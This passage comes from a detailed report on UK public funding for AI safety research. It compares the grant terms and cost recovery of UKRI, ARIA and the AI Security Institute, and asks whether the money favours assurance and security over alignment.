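Researchers with a council grant can adjust their methods, staffing and most spending without asking UKRI. According to UKRI, universities can use grant funds "without reference to Us" in whatever way best serves the research. They must consult UKRI before adding or removing a major part of the project or changing its fundamental question. UKRI may then ask for a revised proposal.

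ARIA must consent in writing to any change to the agreed work. The next quarterly review would be a natural time for the lecturer to ask, and ARIA could then increase the grant. It more than doubled Birmingham's applications grant without a new competition. A research council can extend a project, but normally without extra money, so she would have to apply again to expand her work.

DSIT does not allow the university to change the work, though the two sides could presumably agree to amend the contract in writing. DSIT can change the scope or the amount of money by giving reasonable notice. Its agreement is therefore more one-sided than ARIA's, which requires the university's signature on any change.

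That signature offers limited protection, however. If ARIA asked the lecturer to study attacks on banking software instead, she could object that her team lacked the expertise, which seems reasonable. But ARIA could end the grant with 60 days' notice, so in practice she would have to persuade the programme director.

### Owning and publishing the results

The university owns what it invents under all three sets of terms. They differ in what it can do with the results.

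UKRI leaves universities to manage their own inventions, though it can claim ownership in individual cases to exploit them for the national benefit. ARIA attaches conditions meant to create companies and keep the benefits in Britain:

- If researchers start a company to sell the results, the university can take no more than 10% of the shares in return for the intellectual property, or charge a limited royalty instead. Universities can still buy shares for cash like any other investor.
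- If the university sells the results or licenses them commercially to a foreign-owned organisation, it must collect an extra 25% of the price for ARIA.

A company counts as foreign-owned if its ultimate parent has its headquarters abroad. This includes Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American parent. If the lecturer's university licensed a tool to DeepMind for £400,000, the university would have to collect another £100,000 for ARIA. Most of the likely buyers of an AI safety tool are American, so this condition could come up often. It should not affect software that a university gives away, since the 25% is calculated on the price. A university with a basic research grant takes on commercial duties only if it later exploits the results.

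DSIT doesn't restrict sales, but it takes a permanent licence to copy, publish, sell and sublicense everything the project produces, to support other projects. This is useful for safety research because AISI could pass a new testing method to every laboratory that needed it. It also makes it harder to build a business on the results, since investors usually want to know that nobody else can sell the same thing.

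None of the three funders has a general right to stop a paper. UKRI requires researchers to publish and lets them delay briefly to make commercial arrangements. ARIA requires at least 48 hours' notice so that it can discuss a patent first. A machine learning group that finishes a paper the night before a conference deadline and posts it online straight away could unintentionally break this rule. ARIA requires teams with basic research grants to publish within 18 months of the end of the project, but its standard grant sets no such deadline.

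### Partners and other funders

UKRI has the most detailed rules on adding a partner at a foreign university partway through a project. The UK university must check the partner before they start working together, and UKRI must approve the university's plan for managing any serious new security risk. UKRI can also consult security specialists elsewhere in government, and it requires national security clauses in every grant agreement, whatever the subject.

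ARIA tells universities to take account of official guidance on research security and to get its approval for any new subcontractor. DSIT's agreement covers sanctions, terrorism and export controls but doesn't mention that guidance. Oddly, the AI Security Institute's agreement has the least on research security, though the institute may check partners before making an award.

AI safety groups often have several funders, and ARIA and DSIT are stricter than UKRI about money from other sources. Both can treat it as a breach if a university takes money from an organisation whose activities seem likely to damage the reputation of the project or the funder. DSIT also asks universities to disclose any contribution from another funder to the project's costs, and can refuse to allow it. Neither agreement rules out money from AI companies, and AISI would probably not object to it, as several of those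 companies help to fund the Alignment Project.

DSIT also counts it as a breach if any employee of the university "brings the Authority into disrepute". Read literally, this could cover a historian with no connection to the AI researchers who criticises the department on television. DSIT is unlikely to apply it that way, but a university could reasonably ask to limit the clause to people working on the project. After a breach, DSIT can demand the whole grant back, but it must first give the university time to fix anything it considers fixable.

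### When the money stops

Suppose the funder ends the lecturer's grant after nine months, with £90,000 of planned work still to do. ARIA's 60 days' notice would cover about £20,000 of that, and DSIT's 30 working days (six weeks) about £14,000. The government's usual notice period appears to be longer. DSIT's standard conditions gave three months, but it cut this to 30 working days for the Alignment Project.

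The remaining cost falls mainly on the university, which employs the researcher. UKRI and DSIT won't pay redundancy costs. ARIA may pay them for people the university hired for the project, provided the grant letter specifies those people. The letter therefore needs to include the post, even if the lecturer has not yet filled it. ARIA will also cover some unavoidable costs of ending subcontracts.

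On paper, council grants are no safer than ARIA funding. UKRI can end a grant at any time, does not define "reasonable notice", and can cut a grant's value to reflect government decisions about UKRI's budget. A university can at least plan around ARIA's 60 days' notice. In practice, though, an ARIA programme director is expected to stop or redirect projects that no longer serve the programme, as the changes to Safeguarded AI showed. EPSRC's project grants do not depend on a single director's thesis, so EPSRC has less reason to stop one because its strategy has changed.

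If the project runs to its planned end, the lecturer's university sends UKRI a statement of spending within three months. If the statement is late, UKRI takes back 20% of what the project spent, and after six months it takes back everything. ARIA wants a closing report and a certificate from an independent accountant, and can keep asking about the project's impact for years. DSIT also wants independent proof of how the university spent the money.

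### Should one person decide?

ARIA's approach lets a director build something that no single team would propose. The Safeguarded AI programme asked 22 theory teams to work towards one shared definition. A panel that ranks proposals one at a time is badly placed to assemble such a group. A director can also back a subject that few reviewers understand. Several of the theory teams used category theory, which reviewers of AI proposals might have struggled to assess. Peer review also takes more people. AISI's systemic safety competition needed over 150 reviewers to choose 20 small projects.

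However, one person's mistake at ARIA can affect a whole programme. When Dalrymple's forecast of AI progress proved too cautious, every applicant for the £18 million machine learning award lost the work they had put into a proposal. If a research council panel misjudges a proposal, the mistake mostly affects that project alone, and another panel may later fund the same idea.

Outsiders also find it harder to check ARIA's decisions. ARIA is not subject to the Freedom of Information Act, unlike UKRI and most universities. A university that receives a request about its ARIA grant must let ARIA comment before releasing anything. UKRI publishes information from the proposals it funds. ARIA's registers show how much each recipient gets, but not why the director chose that recipient over another.

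The strongest argument for council terms is that they better protect studies with negative results. Safety research is valuable partly because it can show that a favoured idea doesn't work. If the lecturer found that weak models could not reliably supervise stronger ones, that would be an important result, even if she missed her milestones. With a council grant, she could finish the study and publish it. ARIA gives its directors wide freedom, but its grant terms do not promise the same to researchers, so she would depend on the director recognising the result's value at the next quarterly review.

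ARIA could keep its way of choosing projects and still give researchers more freedom afterwards. Tight control makes sense for a team writing software that other teams need by a fixed date, but much less for a theorist testing whether an idea is true. ARIA appears to accept this in Scaling Trust, where it has promised not to apply short-term metrics to fundamental research teams. But unless ARIA amends the standard letter for those teams, they will still have quarterly reviews, and ARIA will be able to end their grants with 60 days' notice.

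## How much of a project's real cost does each funder pay?

A research council usually pays 80% of a project's full cost. ARIA may pay all of it if the university can document the cost, but its simpler option usually pays less than a research council would. The Alignment Project offers to pay 100% of a narrower set of costs, which can also come to less than the research council's 80%.

### What counts as the full cost

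UKRI groups the costs of a project under three main headings:

- Directly incurred costs arise only because of the project, and the university keeps a record of each one. They include a postdoctoral researcher's salary, travel and computing.
- Directly allocated costs are the project's share of things the university already pays for. The main ones are the lecturer's own time and "estates", which covers buildings, utilities, cleaning and security.
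- Indirect costs are the project's share of central services, such as the library, the finance office and personnel.

Universities use the Transparent Approach to Costing (TRAC) to estimate each research project's share of common costs, such as the library. Each year a university takes the spending in its audited accounts and adds a margin for the surplus it needs to survive in the long term. It then divides the total between teaching, research and other activities, using surveys of academics' time and records of how people use its buildings. From research's share, it works out a yearly charge for estates and indirect costs per full-time researcher, and applies that charge to each project according to the staff time involved.

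Because overheads are charged on staff, a project that hires a researcher for a year is charged a year's overheads, while one that spends the same money on cloud computing is charged almost none. UKRI also reduces its payment when people leave. Under an earlier edition of UKRI's grant guidance, a university had to give up the estates and indirect costs of a researcher who left more than six months before the end of the funded post, unless it found a suitable replacement. If overheads are £60,000 a year and the researcher leaves nine months early and is not replaced, the university loses £36,000 of UKRI money but still has to pay for the office.

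These charges are estimates. *Annual TRAC 2024-25* (2026), from England's higher education regulator, the Office for Students, reports that ten UK institutions had submitted plans to correct problems with their data. Six had problems with staff time surveys or workload models, which determine how much cost is assigned to research. David Kernohan, deputy editor of the higher education site Wonkhe, notes that universities with research income averaging £3 million a year or less can apply for an exemption from the full TRAC requirements.

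### One project, several prices

Suppose the lecturer's 18-month project costs £90,000 for the postdoctoral researcher's salary, pension and national insurance, £40,000 for about a third of the lecturer's time, and £20,000 for computing and travel. If estates and indirect costs equal the cost of labour, as in earlier examples, they add £130,000, bringing the full economic cost to £280,000.

| Funder and option | How the payment works | Funder pays | Share of full cost | Left for the university |
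|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research council | 80% of the full cost | £224,000 | 80% | £56,000 |
| Alignment Project, no overheads | Labour and other direct costs | £150,000 | 54% | £130,000 |
| Alignment Project, 20% option | The same, plus 20% of labour | £176,000 | 63% | £104,000 |
| Alignment Project, calculated overheads | Direct costs, plus whatever overheads AISI accepts | £150,000 to £280,000 | 54% to 100% | Up to £130,000 |
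| ARIA, flat rate | Direct costs, plus 25% of labour and 5% of other costs | £183,500 | 66% | £96,500 |
| ARIA, university's own rate | Direct costs, plus overheads at a rate ARIA approves | Depends on the rate | – | – |
| ARIA, full economic cost | The full cost, if the university can prove it | Up to £280,000 | Up to 100% | Possibly nothing |

A research council pays £48,000 more than the Alignment Project's 20% option, even though the Alignment Project offers "100%" and the council 80%, because the percentages apply to different totals. The council pays 80% of £280,000, or £224,000, while the Alignment Project pays all of the £176,000 it counts as eligible.

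For this project, the 20% option would pay more than a research council only if estates and indirect costs were below £70,000, and ARIA's flat rate would do so only if they were below about £79,000.

It also depends on what the project buys. Suppose another group spends £60,000 on labour and £150,000 on cloud computing, with £60,000 of overheads. The full cost is £270,000, of which a research council pays £216,000. The Alignment Project's 20% option pays £222,000 and ARIA's flat rate £232,500, so both now pay more than the council. The flat rates therefore suit groups that run large experiments better than theorists, whose main cost is people. This is awkward for the Alignment Project, which set out to attract mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists.

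### What the rules leave out

UKRI asks applicants to state the full cost of a project, but they don't have to justify the estates charge. Some costs are not eligible, including publication fees for journal articles and conference papers, basic computing equipment and any allowance for unexpected costs. The university has to pay for these on top of its £56,000.

The Alignment Project's calculated option for overheads could pay far more than its 20% option. However, UK AISI limits overheads to items that "directly impact and support the project", and its cost guidance mentions neither full economic costing nor TRAC. Staff decide whether each amount claimed is appropriate. They might accept a university's TRAC rate, or remove the margin for long-term survival and some central service costs.

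The 20% option needs no extra paperwork, and AISI told applicants that choosing it would speed up the processing of successful bids. This appealed to teams with about four weeks to write a full proposal. But the lecturer's university could be giving up as much as £104,000 by avoiding some calculations, so it should at least have tried the other option.

Partnerships can recover even less. Only the host organisation can claim overheads from the Alignment Project, so a partner university that employed half the staff would apparently get none for its own buildings and services. The lecturer would also need detailed records of her time on the project, because the Alignment Project pays only for staff time that an auditor can trace.

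ARIA (2026) accepts TRAC as a costing method in its spending guidance, which makes its full-cost option the best of the published offers. ARIA can still reject a calculation it finds unconvincing, and it requires all spending to be value for money. The lecturer's project would cost ARIA 53% more at full cost than at the flat rate, for the same research. A programme director with a fixed budget might therefore prefer the cheaper bid, and in a call with a maximum award, a university that claimed its full costs might have to propose less work.

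ARIA lets companies include a profit of up to 10% in a research contract, but universities with grants can claim only their costs. A TRAC rate partly makes up for this because it includes a margin.

Because the rules differ, the size of an award is also a poor guide to how much research it supports. A £500,000 ARIA grant at full cost supports £500,000 of research. A £500,000 research council grant supports £625,000, because the university adds £125,000. With ARIA's flat rate and the lecturer's mix of costs, £500,000 would support about £763,000 of research, and the university would pay more than a third of that. ARIA's registers do not show which option each university used, so they are not enough on their own to adjust the award totals for this.

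### Does AISI's £200,000 limit apply to the whole cost?

The Systemic AI Safety Grants used UKRI's standard terms, and academic applicants followed EPSRC's guidance on costs, so AISI probably paid universities 80% of the full cost. AISI confirmed that this rate applied to subcontractors unless UKRI stated otherwise.

But AISI did not explain whether its £200,000 "budget limit" applied to the full cost or to its own share:

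| If the limit applied to | Largest project | AISI pays | University pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full cost | £200,000 | £160,000 | £40,000 |
| AISI's share | £250,000 | £200,000 | £50,000 |

AISI's announced budget suggests that the £200,000 limit applied to the grant rather than the project's full cost. AISI planned to spend £4 million on about 20 projects, or about £200,000 each. If the limit had applied to the full cost, 20 university projects could have received only £3.2 million. This isn't conclusive, because 20 was a rough target and AISI also invited businesses, which followed different cost rules.

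The estimate of what universities received depends on which reading is correct. The 17 university-led projects could have won at most £2.7 million in total under the first reading and £3.4 million under the second. The lecturer's project would be too expensive under either reading.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) issued separate cost guidance for the Challenge Fund by June 2025, after applicants found budgeting confusing. It announced the guidance without giving an overhead rate or explaining the basis of the £200,000 limit. AISI opened the Alignment Project weeks later and may have used similar rules for both. If so, on the 20% option, the Challenge Fund would have paid £176,000 for the lecturer's project, which is within the limit, and her university would have paid £104,000.

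### Why 80% turns into 70%

Universities recover less from the research councils than the usual rate suggests. According to the Office for Students, universities in England and Northern Ireland recovered 69.8% of the full cost of research council projects in 2024–25, up from 68.0% a year earlier.

One reason is that researchers ask for too little. UKRI's *Research financial sustainability* (2026) describes applicants who claim less staff time than the work needs, to make a proposal look competitive or fit a funding limit. Suppose the lecturer claims £20,000 for her own time instead of £40,000, but still does all the work. The overheads she claims also fall by £20,000, so the stated cost is £240,000 and UKRI pays £192,000, which is 69% of the true cost and close to the national average. Universities sometimes also offer their own money, known as matched funding, to strengthen a bid.

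Inflation widens the gap on long grants. UKRI includes an annual increase in its grants, currently 2.48%, but sets the rate in advance. If a university's costs rose by 4% a year, a five-year grant would be nearly 6% short in its final year. This would affect the fundamental AI labs, which hope for five-year grants, more than AISI's one-year projects.

If each of the two labs eventually receives its £30 million share of EPSRC's money on the terms of the original call, the universities will have to contribute about £7 million per lab, or £14 million in total. EPSRC pays 100% of its separate training grants for PhD students, but these grants also exclude much of the cost. Universities in England and Northern Ireland recover only 44.2% of the cost of training and supervising research students from all sources of funding combined.

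TRAC also reports that universities recover 78.3% of their costs on research funded by other government departments, a higher share than for the research councils. This category probably includes AISI grants and perhaps ARIA's, but they are too small a part of it for the average to show what share of costs either funder covers.

### Who covers the gap?

Across all funders, UK universities recovered 67.0% of the cost of their research in 2024–25, leaving a gap of £6.3 billion. In England and Northern Ireland the rate was 66.6%, down from a peak of 77.8% in 2010–11.

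The latest rate is 0.8 percentage points above the previous year's 65.8%, but the Office for Students estimates that 0.6 points of the rise come from a change in the TRAC method. Donations, endowments and capital grants for research also rose. Excluding this income and the change of method, the recovery rate would have been about 63% in both years. Universities UK, which represents university leaders, calculates in *Recovery of full economic costs* (2026) that recovery fell from 72% in 2016–17 to 67% in 2023–24, while the gap grew from £3.9 billion to £6.2 billion.

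The gap overstates how much money universities failed to collect. About a fifth of research costs in England and Northern Ireland, £3.3 billion, were for research that universities chose to do without an outside sponsor. The full cost also includes a margin for long-term survival, which makes up 7.3% of universities' costs overall. If the margin on research was the same, universities still recovered only about 72% of research costs excluding the margin.

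The margin matters even more to the sector's overall position. In 2024–25, universities in England and Northern Ireland had £1.4 billion more income than spending, but including the £3.5 billion margin turned this into a deficit of £2.1 billion. On the same basis, the deficit for the whole UK was £2.5 billion. The sector as a whole can therefore pay its current bills, but it doesn't earn enough to maintain and replace what it has.

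The block grant, which helps cover the costs that project funders don't pay, was worth £2.1 billion in England and Northern Ireland in 2024–25, nearly twice the £1.1 billion shortfall on research council projects. But universities also use the grant to support their own research, PhD students and charity-funded projects. TRAC already includes it in research income, so the overall gap is what remains after the grant has been counted.

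Overseas students' fees pay for much of the rest, and King's College London identifies them as the main source of cross-subsidy in universities. Teaching these students, along with a smaller number on privately funded courses, produced a surplus of £3.6 billion in England and Northern Ireland, but research and publicly funded teaching together lost £7.2 billion, about twice as much. An AI safety project whose funder pays low overheads therefore depends partly on how many overseas students universities recruit, including those studying subjects unrelated to AI.

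### The fall in overseas students

That income is falling just as universities have come to rely on it. The Office for Students' *Financial sustainability of higher education providers in England 2026*, published in May 2026, shows that 35.8% of universities and other higher education providers in England reported a deficit for 2024–25. Providers expected the share to rise to 42.7% in 2025–26, according to the Office for Students' *OfS warns against persistent over-optimism*.

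The providers expected to recover by recruiting 22.5% more international students and 19.9% more British ones in 2028–29 than in 2024–25. The regulator considered this too optimistic. It calculated that 58.4% of providers would be in deficit by 2028–29 if student recruitment did not grow from 2025–26 and they took no action. In its most severe scenario, the share was 70.3%. From 2028 the government's levy on international students will cost the sector another £570 million.

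An update on 3 December 2026 gave a worse outlook. Providers had expected slight growth in overseas recruitment for 2026–27, but the number of documents they issued to let overseas applicants request a visa fell by 15.3%, according to LBC's *Universities face £1.4bn cash crisis as income from international student recruitment falls*. The regulator estimated that 136 providers (49%) could record deficits in 2026–27, up from an earlier forecast of 86, according to Nairametrics' *UK universities face £1.4 billion income shortfall as international student numbers drop* (2026). The regulator placed 15 providers in its most serious category of financial risk.

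Large research universities are less exposed, and they host most of the AI safety groups named so far. They have recruited more British undergraduates than they forecast and issued 6.7% more visa documents to overseas undergraduates, according to Wonkhe's *OfS sees risks to sector financial stability* (2026). Large teaching universities issued 37.2% fewer visa documents to overseas postgraduates on taught and other courses. A university like Oxford can therefore more easily accept a grant that pays little towards overheads than one like Coventry. But the large research universities' combined surplus also fell in 2024–25, so they have less to spare.

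Universities are already cutting jobs and courses. Restructuring cost those in England and Northern Ireland £243 million in 2024–25, 46.7% more than the year before. That total covers every subject, so it doesn't show how many redundancies were in computing or mathematics. Mathematics seems more vulnerable than computing. According to the Office for Students, undergraduate numbers over the past five years have fallen in the group of subjects that includes mathematics and grown strongly in the group that includes computing. A mathematician working on formal proofs for AI may therefore be in a department with shrinking fee income, even though the government is encouraging the research.

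### Do universities turn down poorly paid work?

Universities UK surveyed its members and research managers in September 2026, and 36 institutions replied. They described what usually happens when the full cost of a proposal exceeds a funder's limit, according to Salmon (2026), in *Universities grasp the nettle of research cost recovery*:

| Most common response | Institutions |
|---|---|
| Varies too much to generalise | 17 |
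| Reduce the lead researchers' time | 10 |
| Reduce the scope of the project | 3 |
| Do not submit the proposal | 3 |
| Pay the difference | 2 |
| Reduce equipment, consumables or travel | 1 |

Only three respondents usually give up the bid, while ten reduce researchers' time, which helps to lower the share of costs covered from 80% to 70%. The survey was small and asked about funding limits rather than low overheads, so it is only indirect evidence of how universities treat schemes like the Alignment Project.

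A university needs to know which funders pay badly before it can sensibly make fewer bids to them. Only 14 of the 36 institutions knew their recovery rates by funder, faculty and discipline, and eight had no figures that could support decisions. Universities UK now recommends that all institutions check their recovery rates and review research they can no longer afford, so more of them may start to limit their bids.

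A grant that doesn't cover a project's full cost can still be worth accepting if the alternative is no grant. The university already pays the lecturer's salary and heats her office. If it wins the Alignment Project grant on the 20% option, it spends an extra £110,000 on the researcher, computing and travel. The grant pays £176,000, which leaves £66,000 towards costs the university would have had anyway.

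If she could have won a research council grant for the same time, her university would be £48,000 worse off by choosing the Alignment Project. The case for accepting one Alignment Project grant also does not extend to many, because a university that takes on enough extra researchers eventually needs more offices and support staff.

RAND's *Modelling changes to UKRI's Full Economic Costing policy* (2026) predicts that leading research universities would react little to a change in UKRI's rate, because they also value the prestige and career benefits of grants. Other universities would give more weight to their finances. If this also applies to AISI and ARIA, low overheads would mainly discourage bids from universities outside the leading group, a group AISI had hoped to reach with its small grants. RAND based its predictions on a theoretical model and discussions with officials and universities,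 not on how universities responded to an actual rate change.

### Changes in 2026

UKRI has been trying to close the gap between its usual 80% and what universities actually recover. The changes fall short of a higher rate:

- Since April 2025, UKRI has paid 80% of the cost of all equipment on new calls, with some exceptions, and no longer expects universities to offer matched funding by default.
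- It has raised its annual allowance for inflation from 0.81% to 2.48%.
- Since April 2026 it has been able to pay extra for adjustments that disabled staff need after a project has started.
- In July 2026, in UKRI's *Accurately costing projects to improve research financial sustainability*, it told applicants not to understate their costs and described the belief that cheaper bids do better as "misleading".

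The July statement may not change much by itself. UKRI still sets limits in some calls, and researchers who believe cheaper bids win have little reason to be the first to ask for more. UKRI also told reviewers and panel members to help change the culture of bidding low, which may have more effect because they decide who gets the money.

UKRI and its parent ministry commissioned RAND to study the 80% rate, and RAND published its results in November. With a fixed budget, a higher rate would mean fewer projects. A £10 million budget would pay for 44 projects like the lecturer's at 80%, but 35 at 100%. RAND expects a higher rate to increase competition and perhaps concentrate grants in fewer universities, while a lower one could deter smaller universities from applying. RAND calls its findings exploratory and does not claim to have found the best rate.

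The same month, Universities UK asked UKRI to review its inflation allowance every year and to let universities adjust grants they won during periods of high inflation. CaSE's *Update on the new UKRI strategy and delivery plan* reports that UKRI has promised further measures on cost recovery. Research England plans to maintain its main quality-related block grant in real terms, at £2.2 billion or more a year, according to Innovate UK's *Research England confirms university funding changes from 2027-28*. Research England will end three smaller funds, including one for research culture, which together paid out £390 million over six years.

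UKRI's changes do not apply to ARIA's grants or to the Alignment Project. AISI could make its next academic scheme clearer by stating whether it accepts TRAC rates, as ARIA does, and whether its limit applies to the whole cost or only to its own share.

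## Does the money favour assurance and security over alignment?

The research councils, ARIA and AISI have together put more than twice as much into assurance as into alignment. Responsible AI has also received more than alignment, but security has received slightly less. For ARIA and AISI alone, alignment's share is 27% or 86%, depending on how the Safeguarded AI programme is classified.

These sums are announced budgets or awards, so they leave out what universities contribute from their own funds.

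### A rule for sorting the money

Official descriptions are a poor guide to what a programme funds. Alignment is one of the Challenge Fund's four priorities, but the AI Security Institute calls all four "AI security challenges" on its grants page, while the UK government called them "AI security and safety challenges" in a press release. By the institute's wording, the whole £5 million would count as security funding.

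A more reliable rule is to sort each stream by the question its call asked researchers to answer:

- Alignment: how can people make an AI system do what they intend, or keep it under control if it tries to do something else?
- Assurance and verification: how can someone show, with evidence others can check, that a system meets a stated requirement?
- Security: how can people stop attackers who use AI or target it?
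- Systemic safety: how can institutions and infrastructure cope with AI, whatever the models are like?
- Responsible AI: is the AI that people already use fair, accountable and open to public influence?

The rule does not depend on what the research might be used for later, because almost any safety work could eventually help alignment. Each stream counts once, but if a funder has given part of a programme its own budget, that part counts separately. If a call covers several questions and the funder has not published a split, the money stays unsorted.

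| Direction | Streams | ARIA and AISI | Research councils | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Alignment Project | £27m | – | £27m | 15% |
| Assurance and verification | Safeguarded AI apart from its cybersecurity call; three Trustworthy Autonomous Systems teams; two doctoral centres | £39m | £25m | £64m | 35% |
| Security | Safeguarded AI's cybersecurity call; one Trustworthy Autonomous Systems team | £20m | £3m | £23m | 13% |
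| Systemic safety | Systemic AI Safety Grants | £8.5m | – | £8.5m | 5% |
| Responsible AI | Responsible AI UK; three Trustworthy Autonomous Systems teams or grant rounds on trust, governance and responsibility | – | £44m | £44m | 24% |
| Unsorted | Challenge Fund; the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems hub | £5m | £12m | £17m | 9% |
| All | | £99.5m | £84m | £183.5m | |

The council figures cover only the large named programmes, and they use the average for its funding round as each doctoral centre's amount. A little of the money may be counted twice because UKRI and ARIA both support the Alignment Project.

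The security figure is probably too low, because universities get some security work by other routes. The Alan Turing Institute (2024) invited outside experts to spend three to six months on the security of models, data and machine learning, and on testing AI models' cybersecurity. Its defence and security programme bought this research under service agreements, so lists of safety grants omit it.

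### One programme decides the answer

The four ARIA and AISI budgets total £99.5 million. The Alignment Project's £27 million is 27% of that. If the £59 million for Safeguarded AI also counts as alignment research, the alignment total rises to £86 million, or 86%. Excluding Safeguarded AI's £20 million cybersecurity call reduces the share to 66%.

The other choices matter much less. Moving the entire Challenge Fund into alignment would add five percentage points to alignment's share. Four of the systemic safety projects also come close to alignment: the Oxford study of hard choices, and those at Edinburgh, King's College London and Leeds on how AI agents behave towards one another. At the maximum grant, they would total £800,000, less than 1% of all the funding.

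However, the claim concerns public funding, and some of the Alignment Project's money is private. Excluding OpenAI's £5.6 million leaves at most £21.4 million of public money, which is 23% of the remaining total. The true share is probably lower, because the coalition includes other companies and charities that have not published what they gave.

### Is verification a kind of alignment research?

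The best argument for counting Safeguarded AI as alignment is that it fits the first of AISI's two goals for the Alignment Project, which is to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions "even when they may attempt to carry out such actions". ARIA's original gatekeeper would have done that. If the AI running the small electricity grid tried to cause a blackout, it might propose holding almost no reserve power, but it could not produce a valid proof that the plan was safe, so the checker would reject it. A team proposing such a system could have made a good case for Alignment Project funding.

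The two funders also draw on some of the same people. Shafi Goldwasser, one of the two Alignment Project advisers who favour provable guarantees, co-wrote a paper on models that prove their own correctness, and it is on the reading list for ARIA's new thesis. Another adviser, Buck Shlegeris, runs Redwood Research, which has an ARIA seed grant.

The argument against counting gatekeeper work as alignment comes from AISI's second goal, which is to design systems that do not attempt dangerous actions. A gatekeeper does not change what the AI is trying to do. The AI on the grid would still aim to cause a blackout, and it would be dangerous anywhere without a checker. Some researchers use "alignment" only for this second goal and call the first "control". On that definition, gatekeeper work is not alignment, and neither is some of the work funded by the Alignment Project, which pays for both. AISI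 did not break down the £27 million by goal when it announced the awards.

ARIA's change of direction, which began in autumn 2025, weakened the case for including its programme. In a thesis published in May 2026, ARIA said it now aims to make society more resilient, starting with secure software, rather than to keep powerful AI behind gatekeepers. Its open questions include how aligned AI systems will be and whether to assume that the most advanced models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030". ARIA's approach therefore depends on other people's alignment research.

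But parts of the new programme still fit the definition. ARIA wants tools for "scalable oversight", which means helping people supervise AI that works much faster than they can follow. It also wants monitors that compare events with the mathematical model and warn people when the two diverge. Both would help keep an untrustworthy AI under human oversight. ARIA has not published a separate budget for them.

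The 86% figure is therefore hard to defend. In the cybersecurity call, ARIA asks for software that attackers cannot break, and the AI agents that write it are a means to that end. The 27% figure is a little too low, because it gives ARIA no credit for its work on oversight. A fair estimate is between 27% and 66%, probably nearer the lower end, because much of the remaining money is for databases, proof tools and mathematical languages that would be useful whatever the AI was trying to do.

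### What reached British universities

Budgets are a poor guide to how much universities receive. Universities won only a small part of ARIA's Safeguarded AI funding, about £10.2 million including Birmingham's increase in 2026. University-led systemic safety projects received at most £3.4 million, and AISI does not appear to have published the winners of the Challenge Fund.

The British share of the Alignment Project is the main unknown. At most 48 of its 60 awards can be in Britain, and the real number is probably much lower. The last two rows of the table assume that British universities won eight awards of average size, worth £3.6 million in total.

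| Money counted | Total | Alignment's share if only the Alignment Project counts | Alignment's share if Safeguarded AI counts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four ARIA and AISI budgets | £99.5m | 27% | 86% |
| The four budgets and ARIA's Scaling Trust | £149.3m | 18% | 58% |
| The four budgets and the council programmes | £183.5m | 15% | 47% |
| ARIA and AISI awards to British universities | £17.2m | 21% | 80% |
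| Those awards and the council programmes | £101.2m | 4% | 14% |

Even without the council programmes, the result depends on how one classifies Safeguarded AI. The case for calling it alignment is stronger for its university awards than for the programme as a whole, because ARIA signed almost all of them while it still planned to build a gatekeeper. But it is odd for the classification to depend on the date, since a theorem about string diagrams is the same whether ARIA wants it for gatekeepers or for firewalls.

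If only the Alignment Project counts as alignment funding, British universities would need to have won at least 31 of its 60 awards for alignment funding to make up half of their ARIA and AISI money. That is possible but unlikely, because many of the publicised winners are abroad.

Alignment receives less than half of the money however it is counted, once the council programmes are included. Even if British universities had won all 48 awards, its share would be 18%, or 27% with Safeguarded AI. Those shares rise to 27% and 40% if the council total leaves out Trustworthy Autonomous Systems and the King's doctoral centre, which both began before 2023.

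The councils' individual grants are the most likely place to find unsolicited alignment research, but there is no sign that they include enough to change this balance. With eight Alignment Project awards, they would have to include more than £70 million of alignment research to bring alignment up to half of the funding, even with Safeguarded AI counted as alignment.

The claim is right that alignment gets a small part of the money at British universities, but less accurate about where the rest goes. Of the £84 million in council programmes, £44 million went to responsible AI, compared with about £3 million for security and £25 million for assurance.

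### Did AISI turn away from alignment?

Many critics thought the money favoured assurance and security over alignment when the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Fortune (2025) asked Ian Hogarth, its chair, why the institute no longer focused on societal risks or the danger of future AI getting out of control. LBC's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that technology experts feared the government was "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'". AI Now worried instead that advanced models were unsuitable for defence work because their cyber vulnerabilities threatened national security.

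These critics were judging a new name and a press release, before AISI had opened any grant scheme under that name. Its only scheme before the renaming, the systemic safety grants, had a budget of £8.5 million and did not cover alignment. The two schemes since then had £32 million between them, and 84% of that was for the Alignment Project, which opened less than six months after the renaming.

Senior people at AISI publicly argued for alignment research. At the launch of the Challenge Fund, Hogarth named alignment and human oversight as two of the main open questions in technical AI safety, although the government's announcement was mostly about misuse and national security. When the Alignment Project opened, AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, said that progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough", according to Transformer.

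Grants are a small part of the AI Security Institute's budget, however, so they are weak evidence of what its own staff work on. The institute could have moved its internal research towards crime and cyberattacks while paying outsiders to study alignment. It has also all but ruled out a second round of grants for 2026.

ARIA has moved in the opposite direction. It limited new applications under Safeguarded AI to cybersecurity, and its £49.8 million Scaling Trust programme mainly concerns agents that may be hostile to one another. Both programmes now accept proposals on a rolling basis, while AISI has nothing comparable for alignment. Government funding in 2025 alone could reasonably be read as favouring alignment, but the grants available at the end of 2026 appear to favour assurance and security.

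The research councils have had a steadier preference for assurance. In the AI framework that UKRI published in February 2026, "assured" or "assurance" appears six times, and alignment in the AI sense appears once. Counting words is a crude test, and the framework does contain some aims related to alignment. For example, UKRI wants Britain to lead the world in "human-in-the-loop" systems, in which a person approves or corrects what the AI does. This form of oversight assumes that the person can tell when the AI is wrong, whereas much alignment research, including the complexity theory that AISI funds, addresses cases where they can't.

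UKRI may also be funding what people ask for. Hospitals, regulators and manufacturers need evidence that the systems they buy are reliable, and they can act on it now. Few organisations outside the AI companies have an immediate use for a proof about how to supervise a model more capable than any person. This demand is also a reason for public funders to give more to alignment, because private customers will pay for some assurance research. The companies that build advanced models have a commercial interest in aligning them, but that does not give them a reason to fund independent academics or to publish everything they find.

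### Did research on bias lose out?

A second group of critics was more concerned about discrimination and other harms that AI is already causing than about alignment. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, told Fortune that AI systems can amplify social and political biases and that the government no longer seemed to treat this as a priority. According to LBC, he was "deeply concerned" that ministers had explicitly removed bias from AISI's remit. UKTN (2025) reported that Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change "disappointing" because the institute was moving from bias and transparency to crime and national security.

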